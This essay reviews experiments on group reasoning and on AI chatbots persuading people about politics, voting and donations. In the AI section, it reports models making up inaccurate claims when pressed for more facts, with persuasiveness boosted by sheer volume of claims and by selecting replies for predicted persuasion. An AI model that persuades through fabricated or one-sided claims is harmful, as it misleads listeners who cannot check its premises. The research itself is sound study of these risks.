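In the first experiment, 42 students in Paris answered the bat-and-ball problem and two similar ones. After each answer, they read a printed argument from an earlier participant, with no sign of how confident that person had been. Students who had answered wrongly and read a correct argument switched to the right answer in 18 of 40 cases (45 per cent). Students who had answered correctly and read an argument for the usual wrong answer never switched (0 of 35).

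The second experiment used a logic problem. Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick, who isn't married. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who isn't, and if she isn't married, Paul is looking at her. Most people answer incorrectly that it's impossible to tell without knowing whether Linda is married.

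Of the 166 people who gave the usual wrong answer, 39 per cent switched after reading an argument for the right one, and nearly all of them could then explain why it was right. None of the 19 who had solved the problem switched. Confidence didn't make people harder to persuade. Among those with the wrong answer, 42 per cent of the more confident half switched, compared with 36 per cent of the less confident half, a difference too small to mean much. About a third had said they were as sure of their answer as of anything they believed.

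The researchers also checked whether people were responding to the wording of the argument. They changed the question to whether a married person was looking at another married person, so that the correct answer became "cannot be determined", and showed people the same argument for "yes". Only one of 26 people who had answered correctly changed her mind. This rules out an effect of wording alone, but the flaw was easy to spot because the argument was written for a different question.

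The arguments for wrong answers were weak in all these experiments. They came from people who believed the tempting answer. One argument was that the bat costs a dollar, so the ball must cost ten cents. Somebody who has solved the problem has usually already considered that answer and seen why it fails. The experiments didn't test whether she would resist the best false argument a clever opponent could devise.

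### The same problems in conversation

The third experiment brought back tone of voice, facial expressions and the chance to reply. Students at the University of Neuchâtel worked on the problem about Paul and Linda, first alone and then in groups of three to five, before tackling two new problems alone. On the Paul and Linda problem, 22 per cent were right before discussion and 63 per cent afterwards. In 11 groups at least one member had the right answer beforehand, and all 11 adopted it, although in four of them the most confident member had a wrong answer. In five groups, a single student convinced others who had all agreed on the wrong answer.

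The researchers left out one group that had a correct member but settled on "cannot be determined". Its members reached that answer through argument rather than confidence, reasoning that "married" and "not married" don't cover every case, since a widower might be neither.

The new problems tested whether students had understood the solution or just accepted it. One had the same structure as the original. The other looked similar, but its answer was "cannot be determined", so nobody could solve both by always saying yes. Of the 55 students who had the right answer after discussion, 31 solved both, which they couldn't have done just by deferring to a confident classmate.

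In the fourth experiment, 151 French schoolchildren, mostly aged ten or eleven, worked on three arithmetic problems. In a version of one problem, three birds take 30 minutes to circle a mountain, and the children had to say how long four birds would take. In another, a girl's favourite book is 33rd from the left on a shelf and 44th from the right, and the children had to say how many books there are. In the third, a collector buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it for €90.

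| Problem | Tempting answer | Right answer | Correct alone | Correct after discussion | Groups won over, of those with a correct member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 40 minutes | 30 minutes | 7% | 31% | 6 of 6 |
| Books | 77 | 76 | 13% | 61% | 8 of 9 |
| Stamp | €10 profit | €20 profit | 25% | 56% | 8 of 13 |

On the first two problems, the children with the right answer got their groups to choose it even when others were more confident. In 12 groups the most confident child was wrong, and 11 of these groups still chose the right answer. On new versions of the problems, children who had heard the right answer from classmates did about as well as children who had heard an explanation from the experimenter.

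On the stamp problem, however, confident children with the wrong answer often persuaded their group, as confident adults had in a 1967 study of a similar problem. The children with the right answer could justify it by adding 10 and 10 to get 20. But the others could argue that the collector gains €10, loses €10 by buying the stamp back for more than he sold it for, and then gains €10 again. Trouche and colleagues suggest that the correct children couldn't explain what was wrong with this argument. If so, someone with a valid argument may also need to show where the rival argument goes wrong, which can be harder than solving the problem.

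### When confidence wins

Other researchers had found a larger role for confidence, even on problems with provable answers. In a 1997 study by Paul Zarnoth and Janet Sniezek, which Trouche and colleagues discuss, pairs of people solved easy mathematical problems. All 24 pairs whose more confident member was right chose the right answer, but seven of the 12 pairs whose more confident member was wrong chose the wrong one. Nicholas Aramovich and James Larson reported in 2013 that confidence influenced people's preferences during group discussion more than correctness did. Members who alone had the right answer but were unsure of it often didn't speak up.

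Trouche and colleagues offer a partial explanation. On a multiple-choice question, some people guess the right answer. They have little confidence and no argument, so they can't be expected to convince anybody. The 2014 experiments excluded lucky guesses by counting an answer as correct only if the person could justify it.

That seems a fair way to test whether people *can* follow a good argument. It addresses Aramovich and Larson's finding about silence less well, because an argument can't persuade anyone if nobody voices it. Trouche and colleagues say that they looked for the problems most favourable to argument. Their results show what people can do when a correct member speaks up and can prove her point. The earlier studies show that one of those conditions can easily fail.

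A group sometimes does best to follow its most confident member. Suppose one juror is 76 per cent sure that a suspect is innocent, while two others are 51 per cent sure that he's guilty. A simple majority would convict. But if all three judge their own reliability correctly and formed their opinions independently, it is better to multiply their odds, as in Bayes' rule. The first juror's odds of innocence are 76/24. Dividing them by 51/49 for each of the other two gives about 3 to 1, so the group should be roughly 75 per cent sure that the suspect is innocent. Statisticians call this confidence-weighted majority voting. A vote with confidence *c* gets the weight log(*c* / (1 − *c*)), and the side with the greater total weight wins.

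Meyen, Sigg and colleagues (2021), in *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting*, compared this formula with real discussions in seven groups of three students. Each student watched a rapid series of red and blue discs and judged whether a fair coin or a biased one had produced it. Students in the same group saw different series from the same coin and then conferred. The groups chose the better-supported coin 76 per cent of the time. Combining the students' private answers by the formula also gave 76 per cent, while simple majority votes gave 67 per cent. The real groups took confidence into account but weighted their members somewhat more equally than the formula would.

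Seven groups is a small sample, but the result makes sense. A student who has watched a dozen discs flash past can offer little argument beyond her impression that there was a lot of red. Her confidence was also informative, because students in this task were generally more confident when their evidence was stronger. People are confident in their wrong answers to the bat-and-ball problem, so confidence is a much poorer guide there, but they can check an answer by doing the arithmetic. Listeners risk being misled on questions where they can check neither the argument nor whether the speaker's confidence is justified.

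### How a counterintuitive answer spreads

A persuasive argument affects more people if those it convinces can then convince others. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017), in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, tested this with 226 first-year students in Lyon, in 12 groups of 11 to 25. The students sat in rows and worked on a problem alone for five minutes. After that, half the groups could talk with their neighbours, while the other half could look at their neighbours' answers but not speak. Everyone wrote down an answer each minute.

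When students could talk, the right answers to the bat-and-ball and Paul-and-Linda problems spread from neighbour to neighbour until nearly everyone accepted them. Only two of 14 students in one group and three of 24 in another had started with the right answer. Most of those who were wrong had been very confident. Students improved no faster when they saw other people's answers in silence than when they thought alone. One discussion group started with no correct member and never found the answer.

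The researchers then passed written arguments about Paul and Linda along chains of people recruited online. At each step, people with the wrong answer read an argument for the right one. The researchers picked someone who had been convinced and passed that person's explanation to the next group. After eight steps, the arguments were as convincing as at the start. People seemed to be rebuilding the argument from their understanding of it, since many wrote fuller versions than they had read. In a follow-up, some people read only a garbled remark that Linda's marital status didn't matter. It convinced fewer people than a full argument did, but 18 of the 26 people it convinced then wrote a complete explanation.

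The chains somewhat overstate how well the arguments spread, because the researchers passed on only complete and correct ones. Outside an experiment, many people who accept a conclusion repeat the argument for it badly or not at all. Claidière and colleagues allowed for this in a simple model. Each generation has 1,000 people, of whom 10 per cent find the answer themselves, and each of the others hears one argument from the previous generation. If *p* is the share of people with a correct argument and *T* is the chance that someone who hears such an argument both accepts it and can repeat it, then *p* settles at the value where *p* = 0.1 + 0.9*Tp*. Even when *T* is 90 per cent, only 53 per cent of people end up with a correct argument, and when *T* is 50 per cent, only 18 per cent do. If each person hears three arguments instead of one, a *T* of 50 per cent is enough to convince about half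 the population. A good argument may therefore need repetition to become widespread, even when it's as short as this one.

A majority's or an authority's answer had much less effect without an argument. Nobody with the usual wrong answer changed it when told that 45 of 50 earlier participants had given a certain answer. When people also read an argument for each side, 62 per cent switched to the right answer if the majority supported it, and 47 per cent if the majority opposed it. The difference wasn't statistically significant, though the sample was too small to detect a modest effect.

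When the experimenters announced the right answer without an argument, 39 per cent of those who had been wrong accepted it, compared with 78 per cent when they added an argument. Only about a third of those who had accepted the answer without an argument could justify it, and the faulty justifications they wrote convinced almost nobody else.

### Whether discussion makes crowds wiser

When many people guess a number independently, their errors partly cancel, and the average is often better than most of the individual guesses. Talking first can make the average less accurate, which is a well-known reason to keep people apart before asking what they think. Suppose two people guess 100 and 190 for the number of goals in a World Cup that had 145. Each is off by 45, but their average is exactly right. If they talk and settle on 160, both guesses improve, but the average is now off by 15.

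Mercier and Claidière (2021), in *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?*, tested the effect of discussion on 1,958 visitors to a science festival in 11 French towns. The visitors sat in groups of about 20 to more than 200, thought about one problem in silence, and then talked to their neighbours. On the problem about Paul and Linda, correct answers rose from 12 to 84 per cent. On a version of the bat-and-ball problem with a baguette and a sweet, they rose from 41 to 91 per cent. Among the 13 groups that worked on these problems, a majority vote would have given the right answer in two before discussion and in all 13 afterwards.

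Questions of fact gave more mixed results. Some groups estimated the number of lifts in the Empire State Building (73), and others the number of goals in the 2010 World Cup (145). Individual guesses improved on both questions. Nearly everybody had guessed too low on the lifts, so discussion raised the guesses, and the average improved in all six groups. For the goals, discussion mostly made the wildest guesses less extreme. The typical individual error fell from 96 goals to 52, but the group average improved in two groups and got worse in the other two.

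In nine of the ten groups that estimated a number, people moved more towards the true figure than towards their group's initial average. Mercier and Claidière think that arguments caused this, which is plausible. But a person who remembers the score of every match can help her neighbours without giving much of an argument, and the study can't separate the effect of sharing reasons from that of sharing facts. In the logic problems everyone had the same facts, so the improvement there is better evidence that people recognise good arguments.

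Groups can sometimes reach better answers than any member had alone. Mercier and Landemore (2012), in *Reasoning Is for Arguing*, describe a study in which groups of three estimated how many Americans die from various causes. Nearly a third of the groups did better than their best member. Many of the more accurate estimates lay outside the range of the members' first guesses, so those groups weren't just adopting the guess of their most expert member.

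People don't expect discussion to help this much. *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning* (Mercier, Trouche and colleagues, 2015) reports six studies that asked people to estimate how many would solve the Wason task alone and in groups. Americans, Indians, Japanese, European managers and psychologists of reasoning all underestimated the gain from discussion, even after hearing the correct answer explained or solving the task in a group themselves. The psychologists' mistake is the most surprising, since the main results had appeared in their own field's journals. People who underestimate discussion may rely too little on committees and study groups and too much on their own solitary reasoning.

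### Shared beliefs and weak gains

Discussion helps much less when nobody has a reason to question the wrong answer. In the 2024 study, Massolo and colleagues gave 239 Argentine students eight syllogisms to judge, either alone or in groups of three to five. Students working alone judged an average of 5.7 correctly, and groups 6.1. The groups did better on valid arguments but worse on invalid ones with believable conclusions, judging only about half of these correctly, compared with about 61 per cent for students working alone. One of these arguments had the premises that no writer is an actress and that some famous women are actresses, and concluded that some writers are not famous women. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, since the premises would still hold if every writer were a famous woman who didn't act.

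The argumentative theory can explain this result. Everyone in the group believed the conclusion, so nobody had a motive to look for the flaw, and each member could give the others another reason to accept the conclusion.

In *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types* (2025), Massolo and Traversi asked whether truth also wins when the subject is politically charged. One study gave factual syllogisms to 115 students, apparently the same ones as in part of the 2024 article. The other gave 111 students syllogisms about abortion. Groups did somewhat better than individuals in both, with accuracy of 78 per cent against 71 in the factual study and 77 per cent against 67 in the abortion study. They conclude that "truth wins" best describes the groups in the factual study, and majority rule those in the abortion study.

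The evidence for this contrast is thin. The two rules make the same prediction whenever most of a group is right to begin with, and the paper's percentages for the two studies have different denominators. The most informative groups are those in which only one member was right at first. They chose the right answer 27 per cent of the time in the factual study and in seven of 17 cases in the abortion study. The lone correct member therefore usually failed to persuade the group in both studies, and failed more often on the neutral subject. The abortion study also couldn't show much about divided groups, since 92 per cent of its students supported abortion rights.

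Both studies still show that someone with the right answer doesn't always convince the others, even when the answer can be proved. The students had only two options, so many of those who were right may have guessed. Showing that a syllogism is invalid also requires thinking of a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false, which few people have practised.

### Group polarisation

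When people who already agree discuss an issue, they often end up with a more extreme version of their shared view. Psychologists call this group polarisation, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein considered it regular enough to call a law. Mercier and Landemore point out that nearly all the evidence comes from groups whose members leaned the same way beforehand. Groups with mixed opinions tend to move closer together.

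Myside bias can produce both results. People who disagree challenge each other's one-sided reasons, while people who already agree only add more reasons for the same view.

Becoming more extreme in this way may be partly justified. For example, suppose five people each know one reason for a claim, which doubles the odds that it is true, and one weaker reason against it, which divides the odds by 1.5. All the reasons are independent, and everyone started at 50 per cent. Each person alone should be 57 per cent confident. If they shared everything, all five should rise to 81 per cent, because five people's evidence together is stronger than one person's. But if they mention only the reasons in favour, each person hears four more of those and still knows only her own reason against. If she doesn't allow for the reasons left out, she rises to 96 per cent. All five are then overconfident because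 they didn't share their reasons against the claim, even though nobody lied or misjudged how strong a reason was.

In a study by Kasper Hansen, which Mercier and Landemore describe, participants learned more facts that supported their existing view when they discussed a political issue with family and friends. During a weekend of organised discussion with people who disagreed, they learned more of the facts on the other side.

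Mercier and Landemore suggest that a group vote before it starts talking. If everyone agrees, the group can skip the discussion or have someone play devil's advocate. Debates between AI systems in front of a human judge are based on the same idea of presenting both sides.

### Conditions under which discussion helps

Laughlin and Alan Ellis set out in 1986 what a group needs for truth to win. Members who can't solve the problem must know enough to recognise a correct solution when they hear one. The member who has solved it must have the ability, motivation and time to explain it. In a 1993 study by Iris Levin and Sharone Druyan, thirteen-year-olds did not meet the first condition. They discussed a physics problem that depended on the difference between ordinary speed and speed of rotation, and gave more wrong answers afterwards than before.

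Checkable answers matter most, since a false answer cannot have a sound proof. On moral and political questions, people can agree on every fact and still weigh those facts differently, and researchers have no correct answers against which to judge whether a group has improved. Mercier and Claidière also asked some of their festival visitors how much compensation someone should get for losing a little finger at work, but they left the results out of the main article because the question had no correct answer.

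Real disagreement is almost as important, and people have to voice it. One student who understands the problem about Paul and Linda is enough to convince a whole group, but not if she keeps quiet because she's unsure of herself. In a later chapter on collaborative reasoning, Moshman notes that groups can also be less rational than their members, and stresses respect both for reasons and for the people who give them.

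The last condition is a shared interest in finding the truth. In nearly all these experiments, the group's task was to agree on an answer, and no member stood to gain from misleading the rest. Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007), in *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?*, found that this condition is not always necessary. They replaced discussion of the Wason task with auctions in which participants competed, and people learned as much as they did in cooperative groups. But the participants also learned from their payoffs, which showed how well they were doing. People who hear a one-sided case about a medicine or a tax seldom get such feedback, and it may come too late to help them.

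## Trials in which AI systems argue with people

In the group experiments, nearly all the speakers believed what they said and wanted the group to find the right answer, but a large language model will argue for whichever side it is told to. Researchers have let these models argue with tens of thousands of people, mostly about politics, where hardly anyone can prove a conclusion and listeners have to take most of the premises on trust.

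### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest of these trials are three experiments that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues reported in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025). In them, 76,977 adults in the UK each chatted with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them of one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The persuasive effect is the difference in final agreement between these participants and a control group that no model had tried to persuade.

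A conversation with the model GPT-4o persuaded people more than a 200-word message it wrote. The message moved them 6.1 points, and the conversation moved them about 3 points more. But in two US studies reported in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), neither interactive nor tailored messages clearly persuaded people more than a generic one.

With so many participants, Hackenburg and Tappin's team could also measure how much each change to a model added.

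| Change | Gain in persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but with different later training | 3.5 |
| Choosing each reply with a second model that predicts persuasion (open-source models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to give facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
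| Giving the model information about the listener | 0.4 |

Like the advocate who keeps trying, the chatbot in the third row drafted at least 12 replies at each turn. The second model picked the one it predicted would change the listener's mind most, and the listener saw only that reply. With this help, a model small enough to run on a laptop became at least as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o. The gain was smaller for the leading commercial models, about 0.6 points, possibly because their drafts were too similar to leave much choice.

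Telling the model to give facts and evidence was the most persuasive of the eight strategies the researchers tried. Some strategies from recent psychology were less persuasive than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. One of these was moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values. Personalisation added little, even when the researchers gave the model the listener's age, politics, initial opinion and reasons for holding it.

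The models tended to be more persuasive when they made more fact-checkable claims, whatever strategy they used. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and claim density accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect across all experimental conditions.

In *Language models are persuasive*, the psychologist Tom Stafford calls these results good news for human rationality, because the models persuaded people by citing evidence and making arguments, as people do. The argumentative theory would lead one to expect this. If listeners look for reasons, a persuader should gain more by supplying reasons than by guessing at the listener's personality.

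But the number of claims is a poor measure of an argument's quality. The experiments varied how many facts the models gave, and did not separately vary how well those facts supported the position. The results therefore show that people respond to information, but not specifically that they respond to good arguments.

### The fall in accuracy

A model with web search checked 466,769 of the chatbots' claims and rated 81 per cent of them accurate. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. However, most of the changes that made the chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate. When the newer version of GPT-4o was instructed to give facts and evidence, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions.

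The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points if they were initially opposed. In those conversations the models made an average of 22.5 claims, of which 30 per cent, or about seven, were inaccurate. Across all conditions they made an average of 5.6 claims, of which 16 per cent, or about one, were inaccurate.

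The false claims may not have caused the extra persuasion. David Rand, one of the study's senior researchers, told Science News that "it's not like lies are more compelling than truth" (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). He suspects that a model pressed for more and more facts eventually runs out of accurate ones and makes some up.

To test this, the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, and it became no more persuasive. This is weak evidence, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. A broader comparison supports Rand better, because among conditions with the same number of claims, those with a larger share of inaccurate claims were no more persuasive.

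This is only mildly reassuring. If people were good at spotting false premises, inaccurate claims should have persuaded them *less* than accurate ones.

### Voters and candidates

Political opinions on minor issues may be easy to change. Rand and another team also tested chatbots on people about to choose a president or a government, in a study published in *Nature* in December 2025. Before the 2024 American election, 2,306 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Participants knew that the model would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025).

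Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that a model arguing for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. The 3.9-point shift is about four times the effect of the traditional advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points. News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* quotes Rand as saying that roughly one in ten participants in those countries reported a different voting intention afterwards, compared with one in 25 in the United States.

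Americans may have moved less because they had already heard so much about both candidates. Other experiments have found that information about a candidate persuades voters more when they know less about that candidate, as Bayes' rule would suggest. But the elections differed in many other ways, so this explanation is a guess.

*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) summarises the team's analysis of 27 rhetorical strategies. Giving factual information was again among the best predictors of success. Talking about policy worked better than talking about a candidate's personality. The models rarely appealed to emotion or tried to pre-empt objections, and those strategies worked less well when they did.

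When the researchers prevented a model from using facts, it became far less persuasive. This experimental result is stronger evidence than these correlations. People who had picked a side in a bitter election were therefore persuaded partly by what the chatbot told them, which counts against the idea that partisans only try to dismiss the other side's case.

The chatbots' claims were mostly accurate, but in all three countries the models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones. Rand added that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission". Like Yudkowsky's salesman, a chatbot campaigning for one candidate has no reason to mention the facts that favour the other.

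### Against champion debaters

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI systems argue better than skilled people. They ran four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners, and did not tell listeners whether they were talking to a person or a model. The first three experiments covered ten positions on British policy, and the control group chatted with a model about something non-political.

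The researchers recruited three groups of skilled human persuaders. They ran a tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited back the best tenth or so. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four former world champions. The debaters voted on which policies to argue about and were paid to research them. Top performers won up to £1,000. The third group were professional fundraisers, who had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations at work.

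| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 87 | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional fundraisers | 19 | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters who returned for coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

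In the first two experiments, the AI systems moved listeners 13.9 points on average, compared with 8.3 for the elite debaters. The leads in the table don't equal the difference between these averages because they come from statistical models that combine the experiments in different ways. In the first experiment alone, AI led the debaters by 6.0 points.

No individual came close to the AI average either. The highest individual estimate was 9.9 points, for one of the coached debaters. Of the listeners who began by opposing the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the various groups of people.

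Earlier work had found no such advantage. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), a chatbot using Claude 3.7 Sonnet persuaded people no more than a 30- to 60-second campaign video did. But a campaign can polish a video before anyone sees it, while the debaters in the 2026 study had to write every message during the conversation. The chat program also stopped them from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply. The 2026 result therefore applies to live typed arguments between strangers, and people with prepared answers might do better.

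In the fourth experiment, AI also outperformed people at raising money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 fundraisers from a firm that had collected for the charity for years. Compared with a control conversation, the fundraisers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence.

But methods that change people's opinions may not get them to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports two studies in which chatbots asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions or give money to a cause. The chatbots had sizeable effects on these actions too, but the 2026 paper on debaters cites the studies as evidence that information-dense conversations are less effective at producing political action. The fundraising AI was given the narrower task of explaining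 what an individual donation would achieve.

### Slowing the AI down

The debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds on each, while the AI systems wrote 294 words and began replying in under a second. In the second experiment, the researchers tried to reduce these differences by making changes for both the debaters and the AI systems.

The researchers gave the returning debaters a tool that showed how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and what the AI would have said at any point. The debaters could also practise against the AI. Afterwards they wrote slightly longer messages with more facts, but their gain of 1.0 point was too small to distinguish from chance.

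Limiting the AI to human length and speed had a much larger effect. Under these limits, it wrote about 55 words per message and waited 92 seconds. Its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, to the same level as that of the coached debaters (estimated difference 0.0, 95 per cent confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute most of AI's advantage to the number of claims it can make. The unrestricted AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed one about 12. Listeners rated the slowed AI nearly 12 points lower both on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned from it. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by about half as much. Across 13 human and AI conditions, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect.

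The tie does not entirely fit this explanation. Coaching led the debaters to make about 1.6 more claims per conversation, an increase of 54 per cent, so they must have gone from about three claims to fewer than five. The slowed AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was no more persuasive. Either the debaters' claims were each more persuasive than the AI's, or something besides claims helped the debaters.

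The restriction also made listeners wait, left less room to explain each point, and raised listeners' ratings of how human the AI seemed by 7.5 points. Any of these changes could account for some of the 4.2 points.

### Why more claims might persuade more

Hackenburg and colleagues leave open three explanations of why the number of claims matters. These explanations have very different implications for how well listeners are reasoning.

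Each claim may move people a little further, which is how they should respond under Bayes' rule if the claims are true and independent. But then 37 claims should have moved people roughly three times as far as 12, and they moved them less than one and a half times as far. This could be because many of the claims overlapped, the models made their best points first, or listeners stopped taking them in.

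A longer list is also more likely to contain a claim that a particular listener finds convincing. If each claim has a 10 per cent chance of convincing the listener, the chance that at least one succeeds is 72 per cent with 12 claims (1 − 0.9¹²) and 98 per cent with 37. That is an increase of about a third, close to the pattern in the experiment. But the explanation fits only if the chance per claim is near 10 per cent, because at 5 per cent the figures would be 46 and 85 per cent.

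It is also hard to reconcile with the small benefit of personalisation. If people differed a lot in which facts moved them, a model given a listener's own reasons should have gained more than 0.4 points. But it might still be hard to predict which fact will convince someone, even with a lot of information about her.

If this explanation is right, the listener hears the AI search for a convincing argument. If one claim out of 37 strikes her, she should allow for the 36 that didn't when she judges the case, but the experiments don't show whether people do this.

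Listeners might instead use the number of claims as a shortcut for judging the whole case, as Petty and Cacioppo's students did when the exam was ten years away. AI's lead was somewhat larger among listeners who knew less about the issue (7.0 points against 5.4). This difference fits the shortcut explanation, but it fits the first explanation equally well, because people who know less also have more to learn.

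Two findings count against the idea that AI persuaded people through a simple shortcut. The number of claims in a message predicted persuasion better than the number of words, so length alone does not explain why long messages persuaded people. Opinions based on shortcuts also tend to fade faster than opinions people have thought through, but AI's effect did not fade faster than that of human persuaders.

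All three explanations may be partly right. An experiment could distinguish them by replacing half the claims in a case with the same number of true but barely relevant facts. If listeners were responding to reasons, the altered case should persuade them much less. This would also test the argumentative theory better than any of the present trials does, since the theory predicts that people notice when a premise does little to support its conclusion.

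### Claims that listeners could not check

The 2026 experiments give clearer evidence about how people judge premises. If listeners had discounted false claims, the number of accurate claims should have predicted persuasion better than the total number of claims. Instead, the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 per cent of the variation in persuasion between conditions, while the total accounted for 89 per cent. There were only 13 conditions, so the difference between these figures is weak evidence by itself.

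After the conversation, listeners rated how far their partner had "lied or made things up". These ratings barely correlated with the actual share of inaccurate claims (0.05). Listeners also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

Mercier and Sperber could answer that these listeners may still have reasoned well, since reasoning in their sense does not include checking whether premises are true. But a listener who accepts false premises as readily as true ones benefits from arguments only when speakers are mostly accurate.

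Some of the AI models in these experiments were more accurate on average than the people they competed with, and others were far less accurate. Whether a listener came away better informed depended on which model the researchers gave her, and she had little ability to tell accurate models from inaccurate ones. These comparisons don't show what happens when a model argues for a false claim, which researchers have tested separately by assigning models to argue for true and false positions.

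### Months later

In September 2026, the researchers asked everyone to return, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated their opinions again, most after about ten months and some after only five. In the conversations the researchers could follow up, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations was also undetectable after about four and a half months. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up.

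In earlier follow-ups, done after a shorter time, more of the persuasive effect remained. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month, and about a third remained in the voter trials.

A listener who had followed Bayes' rule and learned nothing new would not drift back toward their original opinion. But people forget facts, and they go on hearing from friends, newspapers and the other side. Stafford expects that whatever led people to their original opinion will usually influence them again. The decay can't show which of these happened. It also can't show whether people first changed their minds for good reasons, since they can forget a sound argument about as easily as a bad one.

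The small remaining effect helps to rule out the possibility that participants were only telling the researchers what they seemed to want to hear, since a difference produced that way would be unlikely to last for months. Repeated conversations might sustain or increase the effect, but these experiments did not test that.

In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) had 770 Italians discuss climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about maths with a chatbot once a week for four weeks. The participants' convictions stayed largely stable. Those who reported changing their minds more also tended to trust language models more and to enjoy effortful thinking.

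Unlike the others, the study relied on people's own reports of how far they had changed. Its chat program also offered participants ready-made challenges in the first three rounds, such as "Are you sure about what you wrote?" Prompting people to question a chatbot may make them harder to persuade.

### Arguing back less

Without such prompts, people seem to question an AI less than they would a person. The marketing researcher Geoff Tomaino and his co-author S. Jung told participants they would discuss a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better, with either a chatbot or another participant. A language model actually wrote all the replies and always argued against the participant's initial view.

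*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) reports that people who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more persuaded. They used fewer words like "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position. They apparently saw little point in arguing with an AI. In pilot studies, people had rated AI as harder to persuade than a person, often because they thought it had no real opinions or that its position was fixed in advance.

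*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) reports that three changes reduced or removed AI's advantage: telling participants that the AI was open to persuasion, asking them to persuade their partner, and giving them a message they couldn't answer.

These results fit the argumentative theory well. If people produce reasons mainly to convince others, they should produce fewer when they think the other side can't be convinced, and start again when they have an audience worth persuading, as they did. This behavior is harder to explain if people produce reasons mainly to check their own beliefs, because a challenge from a chatbot is as good an occasion to check them as a challenge from a person.

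It is less clear whether people judge arguments better or worse when they argue back less. On Mercier and Sperber's account, people who stop defending a position should judge the opposing argument more fairly. But people are also more likely to accept weak arguments when nobody objects to them. Tomaino's experiments couldn't show which effect was larger, because nobody can prove that morning exercise is better. Varying the quality of the arguments as well as the label would help settle the question.

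Reduced counterarguing may also explain some of AI's lead over the debaters. Nobody told those listeners whom they were talking to, but many could have guessed from a reply of nearly 300 words that arrived immediately. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may have given listeners less chance to think of objections. The slowed AI may have lost some of its advantage because it gave listeners time to object and seemed more human, as well as because it made fewer claims.

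### Labelling messages as AI-made

People might trust a message less if they knew a machine had written it. The European Union's AI Act requires labels on AI-made content, and several proposed laws would too. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, tested whether such labels make messages less persuasive to 1,601 Americans. Everyone read an AI-written message about one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The message came with a label naming an expert AI model as its author, a label naming a human policy expert, or no label.

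Most people believed the labels, but the labels did not significantly change how persuasive the messages were. The messages moved opinions by 9.7 points on average. Those labelled as AI-made had almost exactly the same effect as unlabelled ones, and moved opinions about one point less than those labelled as human-made, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Older people, however, were persuaded less by messages labelled as AI-made than by those labelled as human-made.

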